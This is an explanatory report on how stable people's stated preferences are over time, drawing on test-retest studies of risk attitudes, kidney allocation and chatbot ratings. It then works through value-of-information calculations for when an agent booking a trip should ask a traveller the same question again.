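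In another paper, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) used repeat ratings to remove some of this noise, which made recommendations much more accurate. Asking people to rate everything again would be impractical, so the researchers also studied the benefit of repeating only some ratings. It is best to collect repeat ratings without showing people a prediction, since seeing one shifts their ratings.

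Researchers have studied attitudes to risk on a much larger scale. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 579,114 people who had answered the same questions at least twice, sometimes many years apart. The data covered 358 measures of three kinds: questions about how willing people were to take risks, questions about how often they did risky things such as smoking, and behavioural tasks in which they chose between gambles or played simple games of chance.

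The researchers used a model that separates noise from change by looking at how the correlation between two sets of answers depends on the time t between them:

r(t) = ρ [ 1 − κ + κ s^t ].

Here ρ is the *reliability*, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. κ is the share of those reliable differences that can change, and s is how much of that changeable share remains after each year. With ρ = 0.6, κ = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the correlation is 0.60 for answers given moments apart, 0.54 after one year and 0.40 after five. Random error keeps the correlation below 1 even when no time has passed, and it falls further as people change.

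Self-rated willingness to take risks had an average reliability of 0.61, compared with 0.60 for reports of risky behaviour and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks. The reliability of the reports varied widely by subject, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical questions. The low reliability of the tasks is relevant to the standard gamble in the prenatal-testing method, which also has people choose between a certain outcome and a lottery. The tasks mostly concerned money, so medical gambles could be more reliable, but designers should check this before relying on a few answers.

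A question can get stable answers without measuring the right thing. The average correlation between different measures of risk preference was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or less. Bagaïni and colleagues found that poor reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. An agent that asks "Do you like taking risks?" may get a stable answer that does little to predict which gamble the person would choose.

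The table collects the results from all these studies.

| Study | Task | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues | Controversial kidney pairs | Answers that differ from the person's usual choice | 10–14% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney pairs of varying difficulty | Answers that differ from the person's usual choice | 6–20% |
| Amatriain and colleagues | Rating films | Typical difference between two ratings | 0.56–0.82 stars |
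| Bagaïni and colleagues | Rating one's own willingness to take risks | Reliability | 0.61 |
| Bagaïni and colleagues | Reporting risky behaviour | Reliability | 0.60 |
| Bagaïni and colleagues | Choosing between gambles and similar tasks | Reliability | 0.25 |

These figures can't be ranked from most to least stable, because the kidney studies count how often individuals change their answers, while a correlation also depends on how much people differ. Suppose everybody prefers patient A and chooses B by mistake 1% of the time. Their answers rarely change, but the correlation between sessions is zero because the only differences between people are random. If half the people preferred A and half preferred B, and everyone chose the other patient by mistake 15% of the time, answers would change more often but the correlation would be 0.49.

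The time between answers matters too. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* says that researchers usually wait 7 to 14 days and can regard a correlation of 0.8 as evidence of reliability. The kidney sessions were days apart, while many of the risk surveys were years apart. The number of questions also matters, because a score based on several answers averages out some of the noise.

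### Whether the preference existed before the question

The calculations above treat an unusual answer as a mistake about what the person wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often have no prior preference to be mistaken about. They criticise the use of human ratings to train AI systems, but their argument applies to any agent that asks questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, Converse found that people's answers to some political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many of them had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri's team calls such answers *non-attitudes*. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so a different wording or context can change their answer.

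One of their datasets, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot replies. Some people rated identical exchanges more than once. One person rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

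Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are among all answers, because the researchers looked only at large disagreements. They also relied on their judgement of whether an exchange gave people any basis for a preference, and the person who rated the greeting could have been careless.

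A second dataset provides better evidence that wording matters. People rated how harmful requests to an AI were, and some of the requests were rewordings of others. In 16.7% of comparisons between a request and its rewording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version of it 0.

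The more consistent half of the raters also rated the requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not just random noise that cancels out. Part of this pattern may have a simpler explanation, because someone who rates most harmful requests close to 100 has little room to vary and so will look consistent.

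The opposing view, which has a long history in economics, is that people have stable preferences and each answer measures them with some error. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* summarises an influential argument by Stigler and Becker that changes in prices, incomes and other circumstances can explain differences in people's choices without any change in their preferences. On this view, someone who switches to flexible tickets after starting a new job wants the same things as before, but a cheap ticket no longer provides them.

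Defenders of this view can also model the noise in more detail, with a separate error rate for each person and each question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this often works. They say that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A. But they object to treating a rating of "Hello", or the effect of a question's wording, as the same kind of error.

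The kidney results fit the noise view fairly well, since people were almost perfectly consistent on easy pairs and varied mainly on close ones. But the researchers in those experiments always asked the question the same way. Someone who constructs the same answer from the same display every time will look perfectly stable, even if a different wording would have produced a different answer. To test for this, researchers would have to change the wording between sessions.

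If a traveller has no preference between two fares until the agent asks, the agent may do better to ask about the facts that should decide the choice, such as whether the meeting could move. The traveller may not know, but that question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on its wording.

### What an unstable answer is worth

Suppose now that the preference is fixed and the errors are independent. If each answer is wrong with probability e, two answers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

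d = 2e(1 − e), so that e = [1 − √(1 − 2d)] / 2.

If two answers disagree 15% of the time, each is wrong about 8% of the time. In the flight example, where the agent starts 70% sure of the cheap fare, the VoI of the question is 8(1 − e) − 5.6 as long as the error rate e is below 30%. An 8% error rate lowers the VoI from 2.4 for a truthful answer to about 1.7.

This calculation applies to studies that compare two occasions. Boerstler and colleagues cite one from 2023, in which 8–20% of participants changed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others. Their own figures instead compare each answer with the person's usual answer, so if the usual answer is correct, an instability of 15% means that 15% of answers are wrong, not 8%.

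| What the 15% measures | Each answer is wrong | Two answers disagree | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often two answers disagree | 8% | 15% | 1.7 |
| How often an answer differs from the usual one | 15% | 26% | 1.2 |

The fare question is worth asking in both cases at a question cost of 1, but the net gain is 0.7 in the first and 0.2 in the second. A designer who confused the two measures could easily ask questions that aren't worth asking.

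An average also doesn't show which people are worth asking. On the first controversial pair in Study Two, about one person in six gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time. A single answer from a traveller that inconsistent about fares would have a VoI of zero, while an answer from someone who always answers the same way could have the full VoI of 2.4.

Repeating a question also fails to reveal constant errors, such as a habit of tapping the highlighted fare. But if people waver mainly when both fares suit them about equally, the calculation overstates the loss, because it applies the full penalty to every wrong ticket.

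### When to ask again

An agent that has heard one answer can calculate the value of asking the same question again. The table assumes the errors in the two answers are independent.

| Each answer is wrong | First answer | Agent's confidence in it | VoI of asking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Cheap | 96% | 0 |
| 8% | Flexible | 83% | 0.7 |
| 15% | Cheap | 93% | 0 |
| 15% | Flexible | 71% | 1.1 |

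If the person answers "cheap", the agent gains nothing by asking again. Even if the second answer were "flexible", the two would cancel out and the agent would be back to 70% sure that the person wants the cheap fare, so it would still book it. If the first answer is "flexible", a second answer could change the booking. With a question cost of 1, the agent should then ask again only if 15% of answers are wrong. So an agent should double-check only answers it didn't expect.

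Repeating the question immediately would save the person a second interruption, but they would probably remember their answer and repeat it. If the agent waits a few days, the errors in the two answers are more likely to be independent, though the fare may have gone up by then. The agent could instead ask whether anything about this trip is different. The reply may show whether "flexible" was a slip, an exception for one trip or a lasting change. What the agent should do with earlier answers also depends on which of these it was.

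Stored answers need rechecking eventually, even if they were correct when given. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that something changes in the traveller's life and the agent has to go back to being 70% sure of the cheap fare. If answers are truthful and a question costs 1, the agent should ask whenever its confidence falls below 87.5%. That happens about 27 months after an answer of "cheap" but only about 10 months after "flexible", because a less common preference is less likely to survive a change in circumstances.

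The 2% is only an example, and an agent would have to estimate the rate for each kind of question. Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-rated attitudes to risk are most stable in middle age, so an agent that stores such attitudes should probably check them more often for younger and older people. If the agent knows about an event such as a new job or the birth of a child, that is a better reason to ask than a scheduled date.

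Boerstler and colleagues suggest that asking people once is enough when they are likely to have clear preferences, or when 80–90% consistency is acceptable. It may not matter much if someone wavers between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. For decisions as serious as who gets a kidney, they recommend asking the same people again on different days, so that a policy doesn't depend on someone's passing mood.
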